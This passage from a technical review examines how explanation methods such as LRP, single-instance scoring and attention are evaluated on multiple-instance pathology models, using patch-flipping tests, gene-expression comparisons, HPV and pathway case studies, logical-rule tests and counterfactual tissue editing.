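As the previous section showed, removing an instance lowers the output only if its logit is above the current output. The instance with the highest logit always meets this condition, unless all the remaining logits are equal. Removing instances in Single's order therefore lowers the output at every step if the highest scores go first, and raises it at every step if the lowest go first. LRP's order doesn't guarantee this. When the highest scores go first, it may begin with an instance that has a lot of attention but a below-average logit, and removing that instance raises the output.

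LRP has a different advantage when b = 0. No other ranking can turn a positive output negative with fewer removals. After some instances are removed, the output is the sum of the remaining a_k l_k divided by the sum of the remaining a_k. The divisor is positive, so the output has the same sign as the sum of the remaining LRP scores, and removing the instances with the largest scores first lowers that sum fastest.

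In a small example with both effects, instance 1 is strong evidence but gets very little attention, while instance 2 is weaker evidence but gets a lot.

| Instance | Attention a_k | Logit l_k (Single) | LRP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | +5 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.58 | +2 | +1.16 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −2 | −0.80 |

The output is 0.46. Removing instances in each order gives:

| Order of removal | After one removal | After two removals |
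|---|---|---|
| Single, highest first | +0.37 | −2.00 |
| LRP, highest first | −1.67 | −2.00 |
| Single, lowest first | +2.10 | +5.00 |
| LRP, lowest first | +2.10 | +2.00 |

When the highest-scoring instances are removed first, the prediction reverses after one removal with LRP and after two with Single. But when the lowest-scoring instances are removed first, the model's output rises higher with Single, because Single leaves the instance with the highest logit until the end.

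Which method scores higher depends on whether the test uses raw outputs or probabilities. Averaged over the start and the two removals, the SRG computed from raw outputs is 2.91 for Single and 2.59 for LRP. When a sigmoid first converts the outputs to probabilities, the SRG is 0.39 for Single and 0.50 for LRP. The sigmoid reduces the difference between outputs of 2 and 5 to 0.11, so Single gains little at the end, while LRP's early reversal still counts in full.

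This fits the published pattern fairly well. In 2024, Hense and colleagues recorded probabilities and removed instances only from the top of the ranking, which favours LRP, and LRP led on AttnMIL. In 2026, Single was clearly ahead in regression, where the output has no upper limit, and level with LRP in classification. But this explanation of the benchmark result is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. The risk score in survival models is also bounded, yet Single had a slight lead there. In MambaMIL, the Mamba layer mixes the instances before the pooling, so the calculation doesn't apply, yet Single still did best. Single also includes the effect of every bias below the pooling, which LRP may leave out. A simple, direct check would be to rank the instances in the same AttnMIL slides by l_k and by a_k l_k, and compute the SRG from both logits and probabilities.

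The calculation doesn't extend to TransMIL. On the HPV slide in the previous section, Single's scores all lay between 0.95 and 0.97, although the slide's prediction was close to 0. Ranking those patches therefore relies on differences of at most 0.02 between scores that have little to do with the prediction.

### Is removal a fair test?

Tests that hide part of an image have to put something in its place, and the replacement may confuse the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows this problem in breast MRI. The explanation methods did about as well as random masking when the test replaced regions with a fixed intensity, but clear differences between the methods appeared when the test instead blocked the model's attention to those regions.

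Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that multiple-instance models avoid the problem because they handle bags of varying size, so a bag with patches removed is still a normal input. This is a good argument for the early steps, but it weakens as the bag shrinks. The models were trained on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide. A slide with 10,000 patches falls below that size once about 80 per cent of its patches are removed, and it has only 100 left just before the last step.

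The contents of the bag may be a greater concern than its size. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTER*, measured how predictions change when a model sees only 1,024 patches of a slide. For TP53, choosing patches at random shifted the predicted probability by 0.02 to 0.03, depending on the model, while choosing the patches whose representations had the largest norm shifted it by 0.16 to 0.23. Bags of about a thousand patches are evidently not a problem in themselves, at least for that task. But a removal test selects patches by score rather than at random. Halfway through, the bag contains only the tissue that one method ranked low, a mixture that may not occur on any real slide. If the output changes, the test can't show whether the cause is the loss of evidence or the unusual mixture.

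Jung and colleagues mainly warn about tests that first narrow a slide down to a pool of candidate patches. Judging each method against the prediction for its own pool instead of the whole slide can change which method scores best, as it did in 4 of their 15 comparisons. Patch flipping avoids this problem because every method's curve starts from the same full bag.

A bag with no patches has no embeddings to pool, so both teams feed the model a vector of zeros at the last step. The resulting output may be meaningless, but it is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect how they compare. It adds the same small amount to each area in the 2024 measure and cancels out of the SRG.

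The step size has more effect. On a 10,000-patch slide, a one per cent step removes 100 patches. If the tumour covers ten patches, every method that ranks all ten in its top 100 removes the whole tumour in the first step, and the test can't distinguish between these methods. This may partly explain why, in two of the 2026 settings, both tumour detection on CAMELYON16, some methods in the strong group were not significantly better than some in the weak group. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of the task.

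Removing patches also disturbs TransMIL in ways unrelated to the evidence they contain. In the original design, the remaining patches move to new grid positions, and the landmarks used to approximate attention change. These effects add noise for all methods, though not necessarily equally.

Finally, the test resembles Single, one of the methods being compared. When patches are removed from the lowest score to the highest, the last bag before the empty one holds the top one per cent of patches. Single selects patches that produce a high output without the rest of the slide, and this end of the curve measures almost the same thing. LRP describes each patch's contribution within the full slide. The beginning of the curves may matter more than the end to a reader who wants to know how the model arrived at its actual prediction, but the SRG weights both equally.

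### Independent evidence

The same group developed xMIL-LRP and ran both sets of removal tests. Julius Hense and Mina Jamshidi Idaji share first authorship of both papers, and Klaus-Robert Müller, a senior author of both, also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. The 2026 paper declares that Müller and another author co-founded Aignostics, a company that develops AI for pathology, and that a third author works there. But the group also published the result in which a rival method did better than its own, and it has made its code public.

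The finding about attention has the best support from other studies. *GCE-MIL* reports that existing attention-based methods fail all three of its criteria for good evidence, including that the selected patches be sufficient and necessary for the prediction. Chraki and colleagues removed the most attended patches from correctly classified breast cancer slides and found that AttnMIL's confidence didn't fall steadily. One would expect this if some of those patches had logits below the slide's output.

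There is less outside evidence on the ranking within the strong group. Early and colleagues and Chraki and colleagues tested Single without LRP. Vu and colleagues compared gradient methods on slides and found hardly any difference between integrated gradients and the plain gradient. With the CLAM model, the two scored 0.162 and 0.165 on lung adenocarcinoma, barely above the 0.147 of a random order, and they tied on squamous lung cancer. But in the 2026 benchmark, integrated gradients was clearly better than both simpler gradient methods. The tests differ, since Vu and colleagues insert patches into a bag of the opposite class, but the disagreement suggests that a method's rank in one removal test may not hold in another. Innani and colleagues advise people who use LRP in pathology to report the propagation rules and their settings, compare the scores with Grad-CAM and removal tests, and check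 that the scores are consistent across patient groups and scanners.

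## What have the scores shown about pathology models?

Patch flipping can show that a heatmap reflects the model, but not that the model relies on biology. If a model recognised a cancer type by the marker ink that one hospital leaves on its slides, a faithful heatmap would highlight the ink. Innani and colleagues distinguish two standards, and a model can meet either without the other. A highlighted region has causal validity if changing it changes the model's prediction. An explanation has causability if it fits established pathology and helps a pathologist understand the case.

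Causability is hard to apply to discoveries, since a new sign of disease won't fit established pathology. Comparing the heatmap with a separate measurement of the tissue, such as a protein stain, avoids that problem. A close match supports both the heatmap and the model, because errors in the two are unlikely to cancel out. A mismatch is harder to interpret because either the heatmap or the model could be wrong.

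### Comparing heatmaps with measured gene expression

Bulk measurement, the usual way to measure how active a gene is in a tumour (its expression), gives one value for a whole piece of tissue. Spatial transcriptomics measures expression at many points across a slide, but it is expensive. A multiple-instance model can be trained on bulk values, with one value per bag, and its instance scores might then show where in the tissue the gene is active. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested this on breast cancer slides from four patients in HEST-1k, a public dataset that pairs slides with spatial measurements.

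Four slides are too few bags to train on, so they divided each slide into cut-outs of up to 10 by 10 patches and treated each cut-out as a bag. Each bag's label was the sum of the gene's normalised expression over its patches. They trained TransMIL on the cut-outs from three slides and applied it to those from the fourth, holding out each slide in turn. They never gave the model the expression of individual patches. They then joined the cut-outs' heatmaps into one for the whole slide and correlated the patches' scores with their measured expression.

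They did this for the genes FASN, which codes for an enzyme that makes fatty acids, and ERBB2, which codes for HER2, a drug target in breast cancer. For whole cut-outs, the predictions correlated with the measured sums at 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. The patch-level results varied much more.

| Gene | Slides | Correlation with measured expression (LRP, Single, integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|
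| FASN | 3 | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| FASN | 1 | moderate for Single and integrated gradients, but not for LRP |
| ERBB2 | 2 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| ERBB2 | 1 | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| ERBB2 | 1 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

Attention had lower correlations than the other three methods for both genes. In Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' FASN example, the attention heatmap is noisy and misses the regions of high expression, while the Single heatmap follows them closely.

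LRP's failure on one FASN slide is surprising, because it was the most faithful method for TransMIL in Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' patch-flipping benchmark. Single may suit this task unusually well. The label is a sum over patches, so a model that had learned the task perfectly would return a patch's exact expression when given only that patch. LRP may also have described the model correctly, with the model relying on something other than local FASN activity, such as the surrounding tissue. A patch-flipping test of the gene models might have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper doesn't describe one.

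The correlations may also overstate how well the scores locate expression within a cut-out. Consider a crude heatmap that gives every patch in a cut-out the same score, the cut-out's predicted average. If all cut-outs have the same size, its correlation with the expression of single patches is

ρ √f

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and measured values for whole cut-outs, and f is the share of the variance in patch expression that lies between cut-outs. With ρ = 0.80 and, for illustration, f = 0.4, the result is 0.51. That is close to the lowest of the three good FASN slides, yet this heatmap locates nothing inside a cut-out.

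LRP scores benefit from these differences between cut-outs because the scores in each cut-out add up to the model's output, apart from biases. Attention weights can't benefit, because their total is about the same in every cut-out, whether or not the gene is active there. Some of attention's disadvantage therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. Computing the correlations separately within each cut-out would remove that part and show more clearly how precise the other methods are.

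The sample was small, with only four slides and two genes. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues picked the genes from the 50 most variable ones, requiring non-zero expression in at least 10 per cent of measurement points and a model that could predict the gene well. The task was also easier than the one the method is meant for, because each label covered a cut-out of at most 100 patches. A bulk measurement gives one label for a slide of perhaps 10,000 patches, which provides much less information about where the expression came from.

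They present the experiment as a proof of concept. They hope developers will use spatial measurements to check biomarker models before clinical use, and that researchers can then map gene activity in large slide collections where measuring it would cost too much. Such a check would go beyond the demands of a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. According to Innani and colleagues, the panel considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only advisable.

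### Four patterns of evidence for HPV

In their other application, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues returned to predicting HPV infection in head and neck cancer. The 2024 heatmap of a missed infection had shown what the model responded to on one slide, and they now looked for patterns across all the HPV-positive slides (the paper gives both 42 and 43 as the total). Pathologists know some signs of HPV in these tumours, including many lymphocytes and small tumour cells with dark nuclei, but diagnosis still depends on a protein stain or a molecular test. There could be other visible signs that nobody has described.

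The model was a TransMIL with an AUC of 0.90. The analysis turned each heatmap into a list of cell counts:

1. One program divided the slide into tumour, border and non-tumour tissue. Another, CellViT++, outlined every cell and labelled it as a tumour, inflammatory, connective, epithelial or dead cell.
2. The researchers kept the 10 per cent of patches with the highest LRP scores for the HPV-positive class.
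3. For each slide, they calculated what share of the cells in those patches belonged to each combination of cell type and tissue area.
4. A clustering algorithm grouped the slides by these shares.

On average, 51 per cent of the cells in the top patches were tumour cells inside the tumour, and 18 per cent were inflammatory cells inside the tumour. Both shares varied widely between slides. The algorithm grouped the slides into five clusters, one of which held a single slide that the researchers set aside as an outlier.

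| Group | Main cells in the top-scoring patches | What the pathologist or the slide data added |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Inflammatory cells inside the tumour (44 per cent) | Many lymphocytes in the tumour, a known sign of HPV |
| G2 | Many inflammatory cells outside the tumour | Every slide came from the tonsil |
| G3 | Tumour cells (74 per cent), few inflammatory cells inside the tumour (11 per cent) | Five slides had no typical sign of HPV |
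| G4 | No distinctive share of any of these | No explanation yet |

In G1 the model seems to have learned what pathologists already look for. G2 is more worrying because, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest, the model may have recognised the tumour's site instead of the infection. The tonsil is an immune organ full of lymphocytes, and HPV-related tumours occur mainly in the tonsil and the rest of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. Recognising the site would improve the model's accuracy, since site is a real risk factor, but a doctor already knows where the tumour was.

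The five unusual slides in G3 resembled HPV-negative tumours. They had few or no lymphocytes in the tumour and showed keratinisation, the build-up of a tough protein found in skin. The model still classified many G3 slides correctly. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues think it could have found patterns that the pathologist, one of the paper's authors, did not recognise.

### Discovery or confounding?

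The most basic missing comparison is between the top patches and the rest of each slide. If 74 per cent of all the cells on a slide are tumour cells, a random tenth of its patches will contain about the same share. The groups could therefore reflect differences between the tumours rather than between the model's strategies. Dividing each cell type's share in the top patches by its share in the whole slide would show which cells the model favours. Every slide also has a top tenth, including slides that the model got wrong, so a slide's belonging to a group doesn't show that the group's evidence was enough for a positive prediction.

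For G2, the HPV-negative tonsil tumours would be the most informative. If a tenth of all tumours came from the tonsil, and half of those carried HPV, against 5 per cent of tumours elsewhere, a model that predicted HPV from the site alone would have an AUC of 0.74 overall. Among tonsil tumours, its AUC would be 0.5, because it would give them all the same score. Measuring the HPV model's AUC within each site would show how well it predicts HPV from features other than the site.

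Users can also test a multiple-instance model directly by editing the bag. If the model relies on normal tonsil tissue, removing that tissue from a G2 slide should lower the prediction, and adding tonsil patches to an HPV-negative slide from another site should raise it. This would show whether the model uses the tissue, but not whether the lymphocytes in it are related to the virus.

The G3 slides need different checks. Repeating the laboratory test would rule out wrong labels. Several pathologists could look for signs of HPV without knowing the diagnosis or seeing the heatmap. The slides might also share a hospital or staining style with other HPV-positive slides, and the model could rely on that instead of signs of the disease.

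Schirris (2025) argues in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that explanations of pathology models should be open to criticism, hard to vary and falsifiable. "The model recognises tonsil tissue" meets these criteria because it predicts what will happen on other tonsil slides, whereas "The model sees something that pathologists don't" would fit almost any result. To turn G3 into a discovery, researchers would have to name a feature, such as the shape of the nuclei, and show in new patients that it is associated with HPV at the same site and in slides from different hospitals.

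### Signalling pathways in head and neck cancer

The most thoroughly checked application comes from largely the same group as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' paper, which cites it as concurrent work. In *Digital Spatial Pathway Mapping Reveals Prognostic Tumor States*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of signalling pathways, the chains of molecules that pass on instructions such as "grow" within a cell. Researchers can estimate this activity from gene expression, but gene expression is rarely measured in routine diagnosis.

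They trained Transformer-based models on HPV-negative tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the US collection that also supplied the HPV slides, and tested them on a second collection, CPTAC. Leaving out HPV-positive tumours was a useful precaution, because the models could otherwise have used signs of the virus to predict any pathway that differs with HPV status. LRP then marked the tissue that contributed to predictions for or against pathway activation.

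The team used patch flipping to check that the heatmap scores reflected the model. To compare the heatmaps with the tissue, they used immunohistochemistry, which colours a chosen protein with antibodies, on samples from a separate group of patients. The workflow that Hense and colleagues published with their code aligns each antibody-stained slide with the ordinary slide, adds up the staining within each patch and compares it with the heatmap. This is a demanding test because the models were trained on gene expression from other patients, with no information about the stained proteins.

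Comparing heatmaps with antibody stains doesn't require LRP. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues mention earlier work on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, that similarly compared attention heatmaps with stained slides.

Hense and colleagues also used the heatmaps to compare patients. Their tumour area pathway activity score (TAPAS) is the fraction of a slide's tumour area that the heatmap marks as activated. It doesn't weight activated patches by their scores, which is sensible while nobody has tested what the sizes of the scores mean. But TAPAS depends on the activation threshold. If six of ten tumour patches have positive scores and three of those are barely above zero, raising the threshold slightly from zero lowers TAPAS from 0.6 to 0.3.

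TAPAS, calculated for 1,066 slides from 112 surgical specimens, distinguished two types of tumour. In one, pathways that promote growth were active over much of the tumour. In the other, these pathways were mostly inactive, and the tumours were more likely to come back, even after accounting for the usual clinical and pathological variables. Many readers would have expected the tumours with active growth pathways to come back more often.

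The evidence linking TAPAS to recurrence is weaker than the number of slides suggests, because the 112 specimens come from at most 112 patients. Having nearly ten slides per specimen helps to measure variation within a tumour, but it doesn't add patients. The link also supports TAPAS as a predictor more than it supports the heatmaps, since a score can predict recurrence without measuring what its name suggests. Comparing TAPAS with the model's whole-slide prediction would show what LRP contributes. If both predict recurrence equally well, the heatmap provides an illustration but no additional prognostic information.

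### Other applications

Few other groups have applied LRP to multiple-instance models. In their review of related work, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues name the 2024 xMIL paper, the pathway study and the blood-cell study by Sadafi and colleagues. Only the blood-cell study came from another group. Sadafi and colleagues concluded that researchers still needed to compare the heatmaps systematically with expert annotations before choosing a method for a given application.

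Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, predicting spatial gene expression directly from tissue images with a vision Transformer. They combine LRP with a method that finds recurring visual concepts in the network, because a heatmap alone doesn't show how particular tissue patterns contribute to the prediction. A similar method might help with G3, where the heatmaps highlight tumour cells but don't show what is unusual about them.

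*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) returns to the HPV task and measures how closely a model's behaviour follows readable rules that join tissue features with AND, OR and NOT. In validation on synthetic bags, the method reliably recovered the true rules. In tumour detection, the rules exposed previously hidden model errors. On the head and neck slides, they separated patients by survival more finely than HPV status did. The model may therefore have learned something about the disease beyond the infection it was trained to detect. But the tumour's site could also produce this difference, so the finding needs the same check within each site as G2.

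## What can one score per instance not show?

A model that looks for two kinds of tissue may need to find both, or either one may be enough. A pathologist would want to know which, but the instance scores can be the same in both cases. A heatmap also shows where the evidence is, but not which visual feature of the tissue mattered.

### Two rules with the same scores

Take a bag with one instance of type A, whose embedding is (1, 0), and one of type B, whose embedding is (0, 1). Sum pooling adds the embeddings, so the two pooled features record whether A and B are present, as 1 or 0. Two small heads compute two different rules:

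A and B: y = ReLU(A + B − 1)

A or B: y = ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)

Both output 1 for the full bag. Removing one instance takes the first output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1.

Suppose LRP leaves biases out of the denominator, so the instance scores add up to the output. In the "and" model, a single neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives equal contributions from the two instances, so each instance scores ½. In the "or" model, the output is the difference between two neurons with values of 2 and 1, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The first neuron gives each instance 1 and the second gives each −½, so each instance again scores ½.

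The two instances are interchangeable in both models, so any method that treats them alike, not just LRP, must give them equal scores. If the scores must also add up to 1, each is ½. The same is true of a third model that averages, y = (A + B)/2, where neither instance affects what the other contributes.

LRP-0 with biases included does distinguish the two rules. In the "and" model, the neuron's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so each instance gets the full relevance of 1 and the bias gets −1. In the "or" model, the first neuron still gives each instance 1, but the second now gives each instance −1 and its bias +1. Each instance's total is therefore 0, and the bias receives the whole output.

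| Method | A and B | A or B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, biases left out | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| LRP-0, biases included | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| One-removed | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Single | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

However, this makes the heatmap harder to read. For "and", the scores add up to twice the output, and the −1 needed to correct the sum is not assigned to any patch. For "or", the heatmap is blank, as if neither patch mattered, and the output is attributed to a constant, even though the output would be 0 for an empty bag.

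The separation also depends on how the network happens to compute the rule. The head

y = ReLU(1 − 2 · ReLU(1.5 − A − B))

is another way to write "A and B", with the same output for all four possible bags. When both instances are present, its inner ReLU is inactive and no relevance gets past it. LRP-0 then gives 0 and 0, the same scores as for "or".

A more dependable way to tell the rules apart is to run the model on all four bags and compute

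y(A and B) − y(A alone) − y(B alone) + y(empty bag)

This interaction term is 1 for the "and" model, −1 for the "or" model and 0 for the average. It is a property of the pair of instances, so one score per instance cannot show it.

### Does LRP disentangle interactions?

In 2024, Hense and colleagues wrote that xMIL-LRP "disentangles instance interactions" because it follows relevance through the whole bag. In their view, one-removed and Additive MIL, by contrast, capture only the impact of individual instances. In 2026, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, largely the same group, wrote that the methods in their benchmark, including LRP, "capture only first-order contributions" and can't explicitly model interactions between features.

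A first-order explanation writes the model's output as a sum of terms that each belong to one instance, Σ_k r_k. A second-order explanation has a term for every pair of instances, Σ_k Σ_j r_kj, and higher-order explanations have terms for larger groups. LRP's instance scores are first-order, so they don't separately show what a pair or larger group of instances contributes jointly.

The earlier claim holds in a weaker sense, because an instance's LRP score can depend on the other instances in the bag. In the Adjacent Pairs test, where a 4 is evidence only if the bag also contains a 3, LRP ranked the digits better than the other methods did. But the score of the 4 doesn't identify the 3 as the reason, and the "and" and "or" models show that it may not reveal the kind of interaction either. One-removed, which Hense and colleagues criticised, distinguishes those two models, while LRP with conserved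 instance scores does not.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues say their evaluation has the same limitation. Patch flipping ranks single patches, so it can't measure whether a method identifies which patches work together.

### Scores for pairs and walks

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a way to get second-order scores that explain why a network rates two inputs as similar. The similarity is the dot product of two lists of h features, one computed from each input. BiLRP runs LRP from every feature of both lists, which takes 2h passes. For each feature, it multiplies every score in the first input by every score in the second, then adds up each pair's products over the features. In a ReLU network without biases, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

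The result is simple for two slides with attention-pooled embeddings z and z′. With attention held fixed, instance k contributes a_k h_kd to feature d of z, and instance j of the other slide contributes a′_j h′_jd to feature d of z′. Multiplying these and summing over d gives

r_kj = a_k a′_j (h_k · h′_j)

If a pathologist searched an archive for slides similar to a given one, these pairwise scores would show which patches of the two slides matched. But two slides of 10,000 patches each have 100 million pairs of patches. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) handles a similarly large number of pixel pairs in photographs by pooling them into pairs of image regions and leaving out scores near zero.

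BiLRP explains a similarity between two inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to a classifier's output. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP for networks whose input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. At each layer, every node collects information from its neighbours. A walk is a path that information can take through the layers, with one node per layer. GNN-LRP scores a walk by following only the relevance that passes through those nodes.

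A Transformer with fixed attention weights has much the same structure, with every patch connected to every other. The earlier example of a self-attention layer had two instances with scores of 6.75 and −1.75. Splitting these by the token through which they reached the output gives four walks:

| Start | Through position 1 | Through position 2 | Instance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | +4.50 | +2.25 | +6.75 |
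| Instance 2 | −0.50 | −1.25 | −1.75 |

A third of the first instance's score reached the output through the second patch's token, which the instance score alone doesn't show.

Schnake and colleagues tested whether this extra detail helps by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each explanation and measuring how quickly the output rose. GNN-LRP did better than single-node scores on all seven networks, though the margin varied. It scored 2.29 against 1.39 for node-level LRP on one synthetic task, and 14.04 against 13.18 on an image classifier treated as a grid of 196 nodes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a molecule that damages DNA because of a nitro group attached to a carbon ring. The higher-order method assigned relevance to combinations of atoms, such as carbon with nitrogen, while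 the first-order method could assign it only to single atoms.

Walk scores can show interactions between instances only if the network passes information between them. In AttnMIL with fixed attention, and in the "and" and "or" models, each walk goes directly from one instance to the pooled embedding. The walk scores therefore equal the instance scores and still don't distinguish the two rules. Second derivatives wouldn't distinguish them either, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and those derivatives are zero within each piece.

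The computation required also grows quickly. Xiong and colleagues point out that an explanation of order L for N features has to consider N^L combinations. In a two-layer TransMIL with 10,000 patches, 100 million walks lead from one patch through another to the class token. Schnake and colleagues suggest scoring walks between groups of nodes first and expanding only the most relevant. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) find the highest-scoring walks without computing them all. Their search is exact at the level of neurons and approximate at the level of nodes.

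The shortcut in Xiong and colleagues' 2022 paper may suit slides better. It computes the total relevance of all walks that stay within a chosen set of nodes, using one backward pass that drops any relevance leaving the set. In the table above, the total is 4.50 for instance 1 alone, −1.25 for instance 2 alone, and 5 for the two together. The separate totals add up to 3.25, and the other 1.75 comes from walks that cross between the instances. On a slide, the sets could be tumour patches and immune patches. The class token has to be in every set, so finding the relevance that depends on both patch types would take four passes through TransMIL: one with both types, one with each type alone, and one with only the class token. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues list higher-order explanations of multiple-instance models as future work.

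### Testing logical rules with Symb-xMIL

Luo and colleagues get at interactions by running the model on altered bags. Checking every subset of 10,000 patches would be impossible, so Symb-xMIL first sorts the patches into a few tissue groups:

1. Label every patch with a group, such as tumour or normal tissue.
2. For every combination of groups, including none, run the model on a bag with only those patches.
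3. For each candidate rule, write down whether it is true (1) or false (0) for each combination.
4. Correlate the rule's list with the model's outputs. The correlation is the rule's alignment score.

For bags containing neither A nor B, only A, only B, and both, the "and" model outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. These outputs have a correlation of 1 with the rule "A and B" and 0.33 with "A or B". For the "or" model, the two correlations are reversed. The averaging model outputs 0, ½, ½ and 1, which gives a correlation of 0.82 with both rules although the model follows neither, so a high correlation with one rule means little until it is compared with the correlations for other rules. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that outputs 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 would correlate perfectly with "A and B" while predicting the disease for every bag.

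Symb-xMIL grew out of *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), which scores rules built from "and" and "not", enough to express any logical relationship. The older method correlates these rules with interaction terms instead of outputs, and Luo and colleagues found that it often picked the wrong rule for bags of digits. When the true rule was "4 or 7", its best match was "not both 4 and 7". The two-instance example suggests why, since the interaction terms of the "or" model (0, 1, 1 and −1) have a correlation of 0.87 with "not both" but only 0.17 with "or". Both methods correctly identified the rule "if there is a 4, there is also a 7", with an alignment of 0.67 for the older method and 0.97 for Symb-xMIL.

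Symb-xMIL was unstable at first because the digit models had trained only on bags of 30. On bags of 1 to 12, their accuracy fell as low as 15 per cent. Training on bags of varying size kept accuracy above 92 per cent. The same problem could also affect Single and patch flipping. On CAMELYON16, Luo and colleagues found that varying the size of the training bags between 500 and 5,000 patches made little difference, but a tissue group can be far smaller than 500 patches.

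Luo and colleagues used a TransMIL model for tumour detection, with an AUC of 0.995. They used the pathologists' outlines to label patches as tumour, normal or mixed (containing both). Each of these three groups can be included or left out, which gives eight combinations, so each slide needs only eight runs of the model. They compared the outputs with 39 rules and clustered the 160 tumour slides by their alignment scores.

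| Slides | Most common best rule | Kind of slide |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | Mixed or tumour | Both large and small metastases |
| 41 | If normal, then also mixed | Mostly small metastases |
| 26 | No normal tissue | Almost all large metastases |
| 25 | Normal or mixed | Mostly small metastases |

The last cluster is surprising because normal tissue shouldn't be evidence for a tumour. Luo and colleagues inserted the normal patches from these slides into tumour-free slides, and the prediction flipped to tumour in 21 of 25 cases. They controlled for differences in how the slides were acquired and suspect that the model relies on some spurious signal in the patches.

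The patches might also contain tumour that nobody outlined. In one slide from another cluster, Luo and colleagues show two similar pieces of tissue with similar LRP heatmaps, but only one piece has a tumour annotation. A correct model would also change its prediction if it received unmarked tumour. A pathologist could settle this by re-examining the inserted patches, so the experiment is worth following up even if the model turns out to be right.

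The wording of the rules is less reliable than the clusters. When Luo and colleagues removed every rule containing "not", the clustering stayed 98.5 per cent the same, but "mixed or tumour" replaced "no normal tissue" as a best rule. They treat the best rule as a description of the model's behaviour and don't claim it is the only one. With eight outputs and 39 rules, we should expect some rules to fit almost equally well.

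### The survival result

For HPV, Luo and colleagues divided the patches into five groups by main cell type and whether they lay inside the tumour. They clustered the slides by alignment scores and called a cluster "HPV-like" if more than 20 per cent of its slides were HPV-positive. The HPV-like clusters contained 30 of the 43 positive slides and 35 of the 389 negative ones.

Patients in the HPV-like group lived longer, and the split separated survival slightly better than true HPV status did (p = 0.04 versus p = 0.06). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if survival didn't differ between the groups, and the gap between these two values is too small to mean much. Luo and colleagues tested the split more directly by drawing random groups with the same numbers of HPV-positive and HPV-negative slides. About 9 per cent of these separated survival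 at least as well, so by the usual 5 per cent standard, the rules haven't been shown to add any information about survival beyond HPV status.

Age is another possible explanation. The HPV-positive patients outside the HPV-like group were significantly older, and older patients tend to die sooner. Luo and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis, not as a basis for clinical decisions. The next step would be to repeat the comparison in other patients, adjusting for age and tumour site.

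### Changing the tissue with SCALE

Symb-xMIL can only test features that somebody has already labelled, and neither it nor a heatmap shows which properties of a tumour patch affect the prediction. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) approaches this by generating a counterfactual, an altered version of the slide that the model classifies differently. If the model classifies a slide as HPV-positive, a pathologist can compare the original with a version classified as negative.

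SCALE needs a set of visual features before it can change one. Qin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 141 million patches from 32 cancer types. This network rewrites each patch embedding as a list of 12,288 values, most of them zero. Each entry in the list is a candidate concept, which they illustrate with the ten patches where it is strongest. Some concepts matched familiar patterns, such as gland formation or keratinisation.

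To move a slide towards a target class, SCALE picks the concept whose attention-weighted average differs most between the two classes in the training data. It then shifts the embeddings of the most attended patches towards the average of that concept's ten examples. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, turns the new embeddings into tissue images, using overlapping windows so that neighbouring patches join up. The original encoder and attention model then process the edited slide to show whether the prediction has changed.

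Qin and colleagues tried nine changes of class on 134 slides. The predicted probability of the target class generally rose as they edited more of the tissue, but at very different rates:

| Change | Share of patches edited | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, growth pattern 4 to 5 | 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | 6% | near 1.0 |
| Breast and lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
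| Head and neck, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | near 1.0 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

In the HPV-negative direction, the tissue became more keratinised, which agrees with what pathologists know. The opposite change was much harder to produce. The selected concept was a basaloid pattern, in which the tumour cells resemble the small dark cells at the base of the tissue's lining. Perhaps this pattern isn't enough on its own and the model also relies on other signs, such as lymphocytes. But each new embedding is 90 per cent original, so a stronger edit might have worked.

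Choosing patches by attention makes more sense for editing than for a heatmap. If an edit changes a patch's logit from l_k to l′ and attention stays fixed, the output of a linear head changes by a_k (l′ − l_k), so attention scales the effect of the edit without determining its direction. In all nine cases, editing the most attended patches changed the prediction at least as much as editing random ones. The formula suggests that skipping patches that already resemble the target would work better still.

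Two of six pathologists reviewed each of 30 cases. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those of two simpler variants, one that changed a single concept value and one that generated each window separately. In 58, they found the edited image closer to the target class than the original was. Neither comparison tested whether they could tell the edited tissue from real tissue.

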